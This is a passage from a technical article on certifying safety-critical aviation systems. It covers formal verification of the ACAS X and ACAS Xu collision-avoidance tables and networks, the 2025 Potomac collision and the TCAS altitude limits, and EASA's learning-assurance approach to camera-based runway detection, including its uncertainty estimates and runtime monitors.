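| 20 s | 2% | 30 | 186 | Alert |
| 30 s | 1% | 20 | 18 | Wait |
| 40 s | 0.5% | 15 | 10.8 | Wait |

The computer fills in the table from the top. If the system waits with 20 seconds left, there is a 60% chance that the conflict will still exist ten seconds later. The best choice at that point has a penalty of 310, so waiting has an expected penalty of 186. With 30 seconds left, waiting has a slightly lower expected penalty than alerting. The system therefore does not alert until 20 seconds remain.

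If the penalty for an alert is only 1 point, alerting has the lower expected penalty at both 30 seconds (11 against 12.6) and 40 seconds (6 against 6.6), so the alert comes 20 seconds earlier. Every encounter then produces an alert, and 0.5% end in a near-collision. Waiting until 20 seconds spares 64% of the crews an alert but raises the share of near-collisions to 0.72%. The developers of Auto GCAS settled the same conflict between nuisance and protection with a time limit, while ACAS X settles it through the ratio of the penalty for an alert to the penalty for a near-collision.

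The real ACAS X table is far larger. The version that Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* combined two sub-tables, with 698,819 and 38,053,125 points. ACAS X interpolates between the points and adjusts some results in flight, for instance when the aircraft is close to the ground.

FAA studies cited by the NTSB simulated recorded encounters and found that the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% compared with TCAS and issued 65% fewer alerts. A computer calculates the table from a specified model and set of penalties, so flaws in either carry over to the table. The NTSB describes the system as using machine learning, but the table is not trained on examples as a neural network is.

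### Proving that an advisory is safe

No system can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. Jeannin and colleagues, who worked with the ACAS X developers, therefore looked for the sets of positions and speeds from which each advisory is safe, which they called safe regions.

Their model is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous motion with separate decisions. Suppose a pilot with vertical speed v receives an instruction to climb at a speed of at least w, and responds with a vertical acceleration of at least a. After t seconds, the aircraft has gained at least

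vt + at²/2 while it is still accelerating, and wt − (w − v)²/(2a) once it has reached w.

The pilot may climb faster, so every permitted path lies on or above this curve. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every future moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the curve.

The model lets the pilot take up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory, and during that delay the pilot may accelerate up or down at a third of gravity. The pilot must then accelerate at a quarter of gravity. These assumptions have a large effect. For two aircraft flying level at the same height, one of which is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the formula gives how much warning the climbing aircraft needs before the two come within 500 feet horizontally.

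| Pilot's behaviour | Warning needed |
|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.6 s |
| Flies level for 5 s, then responds | 10.6 s |
| Accelerates downwards for 5 s, then responds | 29.7 s |

A safe region that covers everything the model permits has to allow for the last case.

Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that no near-collision can occur if the aircraft start in a safe region and each new advisory is safe when ACAS X issues it. This is forward invariance again, with an advisory as the control command. The proof does not depend on the contents of the table, so it still holds when the table changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the theorem by transferring it from one formula for the safe regions to an equivalent one that is easier to compute.

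The team then compared the advisory at each point of the table with the advisories they had proved safe there. Parts of the table passed, but in other parts they found counterexamples, situations in which following the advisory could lead to a near-collision. They reported these to the developers.

Some counterexamples are not faults, because the comparison rejected any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it for ever, although ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore also worked out regions in which an advisory is acceptable because a later one can still keep the aircraft safe. This looser test was particularly useful for advisories such as "do not climb", and it exposed unexpected behaviour that the stricter test had missed.

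The proofs assume perfect knowledge of both aircraft and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) relaxed the second assumption by modelling the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. The comparison with the table also checked only the table's grid points and left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, including those for closeness to the ground.

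### Compressing a table into 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the variant for large drones, turns the aircraft left or right. An early version needed a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Its developers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Its inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five actions: a strong or weak turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. The system chooses the action with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

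Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can behave oddly between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties for every input in a given range. With each unit fixed as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations that standard software can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

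Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by letting units break their rule temporarily. For example, suppose a toy network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. This forces the first unit's output to 0.5 while its input is still zero, which breaks the unit's rule. Reluplex repairs the rule by raising the input, and therefore x, to 0.5, and all the equations then hold. It never has to consider "on" and "off" separately. In the full networks, it splits a unit into these two cases only after repairing it five times. Settling about 10% of the units as on or off was often enough to determine all the others.

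To prove a property, the program searches for an input that violates it. If there is none, the property holds.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 h |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 h |
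| Intruder directly ahead (two properties): never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | Both hold | 11 h |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 h |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 h |
| Three other tests of consistent advice | 1 for each | All hold | 83 h |

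The times add up to about ten days. The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The property was too strict, which shows that a failed proof can reveal a mistake in the specification as well as in the network. The other failure was a real difference between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

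Katz and colleagues also tested whether small errors in the network's inputs could change its advice. No shift of up to 0.1 in the inputs changed the advice near three of the five sample points, but a shift of 0.05 could change it near the other two.

Later programs are much faster. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, has used these networks as a benchmark with a limit of about two minutes per query, and the leading programs answer nearly all the queries in time. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

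### Rounding errors in the proofs

Computers usually store numbers to a limited precision, using floating-point arithmetic, and small rounding errors can add up over the millions of steps in a proof. Reluplex measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this precaution increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

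Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input the program found, but a report that no violation exists can't be checked this way, and a rounding error could have hidden one. The risk is greatest for a property that holds by a margin close to the size of the rounding error. The Reluplex results are therefore strong evidence but not, strictly speaking, proofs. Katz and colleagues suggest repeating the decisive steps in exact arithmetic, or producing a record that a separate program can check.

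The proof also applies to a network that calculates with exact numbers, while the one in the aircraft rounds. The KeYmaera proofs avoid rounding because they manipulate formulas symbolically, but they cover the safe regions and not the software that interpolates the table.

### Do the aircraft actually collide?

Every property in the table above concerns a single piece of advice. Even if "turn if the intruder is straight ahead" holds for every input, the aircraft may still collide, because the advice changes every second and the aircraft takes time to turn. Closed-loop verification models the motion of both aircraft throughout the encounter.

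In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) assumed conditions that favoured the networks, with perfect sensors, a drone that followed each turn command instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The program rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network, so the number of inputs to check was finite.

The program then worked backwards from all possible near-collisions. It calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have given the advice that led there. It repeated this until no earlier states were left, which meant the system was safe, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, the program had found a complete route to a near-collision.

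The first such route usually appeared in less than a minute. Bak and Tran also found near-collisions when they ran the original networks, without rounding, from the same starting points. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back in front of the intruder. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

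Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, but they were probably avoidable under these assumptions. An intruder flying at 1,200 feet per second, the highest speed considered, takes about 50 seconds to cover ten nautical miles. Even at the lowest speed, 100 feet per second, a drone that makes a strong turn through 90 degrees moves about 1,900 feet sideways in 30 seconds, nearly four times the required distance.

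Bak and Tran then restricted the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners normally cruise, and the system passed. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies to the version with rounded inputs and checks for near-collisions once a second. Two aircraft closing at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the danger zone between checks, so the proof would need to be extended to continuous time, and Bak and Tran outline how to do this.

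Random simulation would probably have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft that started at different heights and found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch. At that rate, about 93% of batches would contain none. Their method also proved the rounded version safe at one fixed pair of low speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. The proof took 61 seconds, whereas an earlier method needed 227 hours of processor time for a simpler system at the same speeds.

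These failures show that a system can reduce collisions overall and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. Developers usually compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system, and this overall comparison can hide such cases. The networks were an early prototype, so their failures do not show that the standard version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

### A collision below the limit

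On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet with a working TCAS II was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 s | A conflict alert begins on the air traffic controller's display |
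| About 20 s | The jet's crew hears "Traffic, traffic" at a height of about 450 ft |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a radio transmission from the helicopter blocks part of the message |
| 15 s | The helicopter's instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight |
| 1 s | The jet's pilots pull the nose up at a height of about 310 ft |

TCAS II never issued a climb advisory to the jet's crew, because it suppresses all resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. The NTSB attributes this limit to the technology available when engineers set it. Aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering advisories in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the limit. The NTSB concluded that the system worked as designed but was ineffective.

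Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not have solved this, because the new system has the same altitude limits. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident, ACAS Xa gave its traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but gave no resolution advisory. The laboratory then changed the limits. In a separate test, it equipped the helicopter with a draft version of ACAS Xr, the helicopter variant.

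| Simulated change | Reduction in the risk of a near-collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, with advisories down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with advisories down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

A rough calculation suggests that a climb advisory could have helped. The jet was descending at about 7 feet per second. If an advisory had come 15 seconds before the collision and the crew had responded after five seconds, the delay assumed in the model of Jeannin and colleagues, the jet would have been about 250 feet higher by the time of the collision.

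In the simulations, the pilots obeyed every resolution advisory, five seconds after a first one and three seconds after a follow-up. The NTSB thought that the PSA crew would probably have obeyed too, because the airline trained its pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicted with an instruction from air traffic control. But pilots might not always obey. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Lower limits could also produce more nuisance advisories. Simulating the accident cannot measure this increase, so the NTSB asked for a study before any change to the limits.

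A proof about the advice alone would not have revealed this problem, because the rule for low altitude would have suppressed the advisories even if the table held a safe one for every position of the two aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues left that rule out of their comparison, along with the other adjustments for closeness to the ground. Anyone including it in a proof would have had to state that the system gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet on descent, where aircraft spend the last minutes of every flight.

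Surveillance data can also fail, because neither TCAS nor ACAS X can detect an aircraft that has no transponder and broadcasts no position. The Black Hawk's transponder was answering queries, so the jet's TCAS could track it, but the helicopter was not broadcasting its position and velocity through ADS-B, the satellite-based system that most aircraft in busy US airspace must use. The NTSB found that this did not contribute to the accident, because the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcasts.

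### Recommendations and present status

In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended requiring the appropriate version of ACAS X on newly built aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and retrofitting existing ones. It also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give advisories at lower altitudes and, if so, to require that change. For helicopters, it asked RTCA to finish the ACAS Xr standard and the FAA to require the system in the airspace around the busiest airports.

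Two bills in Congress address some of these points. The 2026 ALERT Act would require the FAA to complete the study of the altitude limits, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section*. The *Next-Gen Collision Avoidance Act* would give the FAA 180 days to submit a plan for deploying every version of ACAS X.

| Version | Intended aircraft or use | Status |
|---|---|---|
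| Xa | Large airliners | Standard complete since 2018; none in operation as of January 2026 |
| Xo | Special modes added to Xa for parallel runways and visual separation | International rules in force since November 2022 |
| Xu | Large drones | Standard published in December 2020 |
| sXu | Small drones | Standard published in 2022 |
| Xr | Helicopters | Standard still in draft in January 2026; no equipment available |
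| Xp | Light aircraft, using only the positions that others broadcast | Planned |

The international rules for Xa and Xo come from ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021) reported the publication of the ACAS Xu standard, and Unmanned Airspace reports that FAA equipment rules effective from February 2026 include a class of radar designed to support it.

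ACAS Xa has been slow to arrive because European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify in Europe. Airlines are still not required to switch. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep building existing ones indefinitely.

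## Camera-based landing: certifying a component that was trained

Most airliners that land automatically follow radio beams from equipment beside the runway, which many airports lack. A camera could guide an aircraft to any runway in view, but a computer would first have to recognise the runway in the image. Engineers generally use a neural network for this because nobody knows how to write an equally good program by hand.

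Researchers could check the collision avoidance networks for drones against the table that those networks imitate, but the fullest description of what a runway-detection network should do is a large set of images in which someone has marked the runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, is writing rules for trained components. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the uses the agency is considering.

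### From four corners to a position

A typical system works in two stages. The network first locates the four corners of the runway in the image. A conventional program then searches for the position and attitude of the aircraft from which a camera would see the corners in those places. If ξ_i is the surveyed location of corner i and y_i is where the network found it in the image, the program solves

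choose position p and attitude R to minimise Σ ‖y_i − project(ξ_i; p, R)‖²,

where "project" calculates where a point on the ground would appear in the picture.

Small errors in locating the runway's corners in the image can cause large errors in the aircraft's calculated position. The apparent width of a runway is inversely proportional to its distance. If a runway 5 km away is 10 pixels wide in the image, but the corners found by the network make it 9, a program that relied on width alone would overestimate the distance by more than 550 m. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, estimate that errors above two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

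### No line of code to trace

For conventional aviation software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This exposes missing functions and code that has no purpose. A neural network's code is a short program of multiplications and additions that would be much the same if the network recognised cats. Its ability to find runways comes from millions of numerical weights set during training. No single weight implements a requirement such as "ignore taxiways", so an engineer can trace every line of the program without learning whether the network will ignore them.

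The test coverage that DO-178C requires is also meaningless for a typical neural network. A single image runs every statement of the program. Level A also requires testing each condition separately, but this has no useful equivalent when thousands of units each contribute a little to every output.

Proof is also harder than for the collision avoidance networks, which have five inputs, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Researchers can prove that small changes to a given image will not move the predicted corners much, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) cites work of this kind on landing. But nobody can write down the set of all images that show a runway, so nobody can prove that the network is right for every one of them.

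*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) concludes that requirements-based certification is unsuitable for systems built from data. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA instead keeps requirements for the system as a whole and looks for new methods only for the layers that rely on learning.

Developers often just measure a network's accuracy on images they kept out of training. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues object that a good score may not distinguish a network that has learned what runways look like from one that relies on an incidental feature of the data, such as the way a particular simulator draws grass.

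### The landing network

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built the corner-finding stage and a check on its output. The team came from Stanford University and A³, an Airbus subsidiary that also funded the work.

The team started with standard image networks that others had trained on general pictures. Such a network turns an image into a coarse grid of features. The usual final layer flattens the grid into a list and calculates coordinates from it, which discards much of the information about where things are. The team instead had the network score each grid cell for each corner, convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and take the weighted average of the cell positions. For example, if column 6 has a weight of 0.25 and column 7 has 0.75, the corner's horizontal position is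 6.75. This operation, called soft argmax, can locate a corner to a fraction of a grid cell.

| Network | Mean error, usual final layer | Mean error, soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

All the models processed 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop.

The images came from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, with 10,093 for training and 1,261 for validation. Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier than a real landing. The team cropped each image around the runway, which assumes that another component has already found it. They also report splitting the images at random, so pictures of the same runway may have ended up in both groups. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier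 and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset but kept all pictures of each runway in one group, because they are so alike that a random split leaks information about the validation images into training.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues later trained a different type of network on LARD's larger successor. The network's mean error was 1.6 pixels on the training images and 4.4 on the test images, although the median test error was 1.9. A few hard images, many with the runway partly hidden or out of frame, accounted for much of the difference.

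### An error bar for every corner

The 2025 network also outputs a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, as an estimate of its own likely error. Nobody labels images with the correct σ, so the network has to learn it from the training penalty. For a coordinate with an actual error of e, the penalty is, apart from a constant,

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.00 when σ is 1, 1.19 when σ is 2 and 1.51 when σ is 4. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, and it rises when σ is smaller (too much precision) or larger (too little). Over many images, training therefore pushes σ towards the typical error for images of that kind.

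Such estimates are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often they are right. For instance, 90% of the ranges to which the network assigns 90% probability should contain the true position. A network could achieve this by giving the same wide range for every image, so the ranges should also be narrow where the image allows it. Here, the typical σ was about 1 pixel.

The network was slightly overconfident, so Valentin, Katz and colleagues suggest increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the true spread is 1.2 times the stated one, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time contains it only 90% of the time.

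That correction fits the validation images but is not guaranteed to fit others. The same network produces σ and the corner positions, and it learned both in the same training. It may have learned to give a large σ for hazy or distant runways because it saw many of them and got them wrong. If no training image showed a runway under snow, training never penalised a small σ for one. Even for familiar scenes, an average can hide conditions where the correction fits poorly. Ranges that contain the true value nearly 100% of the time on clear days and 90% of the time in haze could still average 95%.

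Dario and colleagues found a similar weakness in another kind of self-check, which flags unusual values in a late layer of the network. When they added strong random noise to their test images, their runway detector was wrong on 82% of them, and the check caught only about 6% of those errors.

### Checking the corners against the runway

Valentin, Katz and colleagues therefore supplemented σ with a check adapted from satellite navigation, in which a receiver with more satellites than it needs tests whether all the signals are consistent with one position. A landing system can do the same because four corners give eight coordinates, while position and attitude are only six unknowns.

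The program finds the position and attitude that fit the corners best and calculates where the corners would appear from there. It then divides each mismatch by the corresponding σ, squares the results and adds them up to get a number s. If the errors follow the distributions that the network stated, s has a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, and

probability that s exceeds t = e^(−t/2).

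A designer who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 images would set t at 13.8. At 30 images a second, this gives a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors are independent. If the true spread is 1.2 times the stated σ, s is 1.44 times too large on average, and the false alarm rate rises to about one in 120 images, or one every four seconds. Increasing σ fixes this but also lets larger errors pass.

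To test the check, the team moved the far end of the runway in the network's predictions by 184 m, imitating a mistake the network had made. The values of s for these cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases, because no aircraft position could make a runway of the known length appear that short with its near end in the right place.

The last step of the published algorithm contains an error. It rejects an image when the mismatch is probable and accepts it when the mismatch is improbable, the reverse of what the surrounding text describes. The check is ordinary code with a clear requirement, so the classical method of tracing and testing would catch this error.

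Valentin, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss a wrong position if the errors of all the corners are perfectly correlated, because the fit can still be perfect. Random errors are also only partly visible to the check, since the fit leaves over only two of the eight dimensions. If these errors were of equal size in every coordinate, on average only a quarter of their squared size would appear in s, and the rest would shift the estimated position.

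Parallel runways are a realistic example. If the network marked the corners of a neighbouring runway of the same size, the geometry would fit and the check would pass. About 64% of the images in the larger dataset come from airports with parallel runways. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues had to paint a small coloured square in the corner of those images to indicate which runway the network should use.

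### Declaring a domain and filling it with data

Under EASA's approach, a developer declares an operational domain for the whole system, then a more detailed operational design domain for the trained component. For runway detection, Dario and colleagues used a domain in which the runway was fully visible and had distinctive markings, the aircraft was on a normal approach to only one runway, and it was daytime with clear weather. The approach had to start no more than three nautical miles out, and the aircraft's path and attitude had to stay within limits. They found that only 64% of the LARD training images were within these limits.

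Evidence is easier to collect in this domain, but the domain covers the conditions in which a pilot needs the least help. Extending it to fog or darkness would make the system more useful but would require much more data.

The data also have to cover the domain without gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the domain into multidimensional boxes and checking how much data each contains. Dario and colleagues describe the landing approach with six numbers, three for position and three for attitude. Dividing each into ten steps gives a million boxes, of which LARD's 12,212 training images could fill at most 1.2%. Adding ten steps for the time of day would give ten million boxes. A developer therefore has to argue that the network behaves similarly in neighbouring boxes, or choose fewer dimensions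 and justify the choice.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA for giving only limited guidance on this step from the system's operating assumptions to evidence about the network. A mistake in this step could repeat the problem of the 737 MAX, where careful work was based on a wrong assumption about the system.

### Learning assurance and the W

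EASA replaces tracing code with learning assurance, which it defines as the planned, systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, generalise to new data and be robust.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA turns this into a W. Developers go down from the requirements to the data and training, then up to verify the trained model. They go down again to convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer, and up through tests of the converted model and the complete system. The converted model needs its own tests because the conversion can change its outputs, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits.

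According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA expects developers following this process to set a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data, verify the model against a formal specification, and provide evidence that it is stable throughout its domain, including in rare cases.

A bound on generalisation depends on how many independent examples the tests contain. The 2,212 test images that Dario and colleagues used show only 79 runways. For testing whether the network works on a new runway, the number of independent examples is closer to 79 than to 2,212. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would show only, with 95% confidence, that the network fails on fewer than about 4% of runways.

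The network was wrong on 20% of the unmodified test images, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. Light artificial fog raised the error rate to 24%, and heavy fog raised it to 29%. Random noise raised it to 32% at the lowest level and 82% at the highest. This small network was only an illustration, but the results show why EASA asks about robustness separately from average accuracy.

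All such evidence applies to one fixed set of weights, so it would no longer apply to a network whose weights changed as it learned in service. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes configuration control in AI assurance and warns that systems may be sensitive to model updates. An airline could still collect images in flight for a later version, but that version would need its own verification.

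### Looking inside the network

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Developers, regulators and accident investigators need detailed information about how a model produces its results. Pilots need information they can understand and use in the time available. A landing system might warn the pilot that its camera-based position estimate is unreliable, while an investigator would want to know which part of the image misled the network.

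Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues tried to provide evidence of the first kind. Their network describes each small patch of an image with 384 numbers. The team expressed each description as a combination of at most eight patterns from a set of 512. They compared how often each pattern occurred in images from four sources: a flight simulator and three satellite or aerial imagery services. They called a pattern "content" if it was about equally common in all four, because it probably represented something about runways, and "style" if it was concentrated in one or two, because it probably represented the look of those images.

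The team argues that regulators should be able to check that a model relies mostly on content. In their network, content patterns accounted for 82% of the influence on the corner positions, but this measure did not distinguish the network from a worse one. A version they trained from scratch scored 80%, a statistically indistinguishable result, although its mean error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The team also set the dividing line between content and style at the median, so half of the patterns counted as content whatever they represented.

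The same patterns can serve as a monitor in flight. The team could tell images with a runway from images without one by checking for just 34 of the 512 patterns. In a random pair with one image of each kind, the image with the runway got the higher score 96% of the time. This is a coarse test, because the images without a runway were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. A landing system would more often have to judge images in which the runway is present but hard to read.

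### Monitors that reject good answers

EASA describes runtime monitoring as covering a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. Dario and colleagues compared three simple monitors on their runway detector. The first used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was inside the declared approach. The second rejected images whose brightness, saturation, level of detail or number of edges was unusual compared with the training images. The third was the check on a late layer of the network. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

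| Monitor | Wrong answers caught (share of all images) | Wrong answers missed (share of all images) | Correct answers rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Declared approach | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's late layer | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
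| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors, and that each catches different ones. But the monitors do this mostly by rejecting 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would catch 41% of the errors. Among the images that pass all three monitors, the error rate is still almost 18%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, which is meant to enforce the limits within which the evidence applies, even if the network works outside them. The monitor of image properties also did much better on damaged images. With the strongest noise, it caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors would not yet be available often enough for safety-critical use.

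### Human oversight and the four levels

EASA classifies AI systems by how decisions and actions are divided between the system and a person. The landing examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible landing system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts recorded approach images after the flight |
| 1 | Gives a person information (1A) or helps with decisions (1B) | Shows the estimated position to a pilot who flies the approach |
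| 2 | Acts automatically in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with a person who can override it | Steers the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Decides and acts with a person as a safeguard (3A) or without supervision (3B) | Lands with a remote supervisor, or with none |

The same network could therefore fall under different levels depending on how the aircraft uses its output. At levels 1 and 2, EASA expects the person to remain accountable, as in current practice.

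EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the role has to be workable, with suitable alerts, training and a way to recover. On an approach at 70 m/s, a supervising pilot has about 80 seconds to monitor the last three nautical miles. If the pilot takes four seconds to react, as Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX, the aircraft travels 280 m in that time. The pilot can judge the camera system's output best when the runway is clearly visible, and has little to compare it with in fog.

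### A limit on criticality

In Issue 02, EASA states that it will initially accept components based on supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only if they contain no items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will initially accept only level D. EASA set these limits because there is little experience with the guidance, and because there is not yet an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

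This restriction is severe for landing. If a wrong position estimate could cause an aircraft to hit the ground before anyone noticed, the failure would be catastrophic and the function would normally need level A. Designers can sometimes give a part a lower level because an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for items inside an AI component. It intends to revisit its limits as it gains experience. The first approved systems are therefore more likely to advise pilots than to replace radio guidance in bad weather.

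### Where the rules stand

Issue 02 is guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects, but it is not yet a regulation. The formal rules have to fit the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to aviation through EASA's own rules. These requirements include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight.

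EASA's first proposal under this arrangement was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant for all areas of aviation. The consultation lasted three months, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. EASA's plan for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, also includes adapting the rules for specific areas such as aircraft design, pilot licensing and air traffic management. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026 to complete the task. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference did not include this second proposal.

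EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no person present.

In the US, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is less detailed, setting out principles and plans instead of objectives for developers to meet. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The landing networks described here are learned, so evidence gathered before approval can remain valid.

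Europe and the US are also developing a joint standard through the engineering bodies EUROCAE and SAE International. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, describes a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. The draft went to open consultation in 2025, and *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) still cited that draft in August 2026. A common standard would matter to manufacturers, who usually want to sell the same aircraft in both markets. They can face delays like the one to ACAS Xa, which one regulator accepted years before the other.

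### Can a good process justify the highest levels?

Engineers disagree about what the safety argument should be based on if trained components are ever to reach levels A and B. One option is to strengthen learning assurance until it is a sufficient basis. Supporters can point out that regulators already accept conventional software because of how it was developed, so they could in principle accept a network on similar grounds.

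The comparison is imperfect because the evidence for a network is mostly statistical, and its strength depends on the data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over a network's large range of inputs. The process for conventional software includes tracing and structural tests, which reveal particular mistakes that an engineer can then correct. Conventional software also has decades of service, while trained components have almost none in critical roles.

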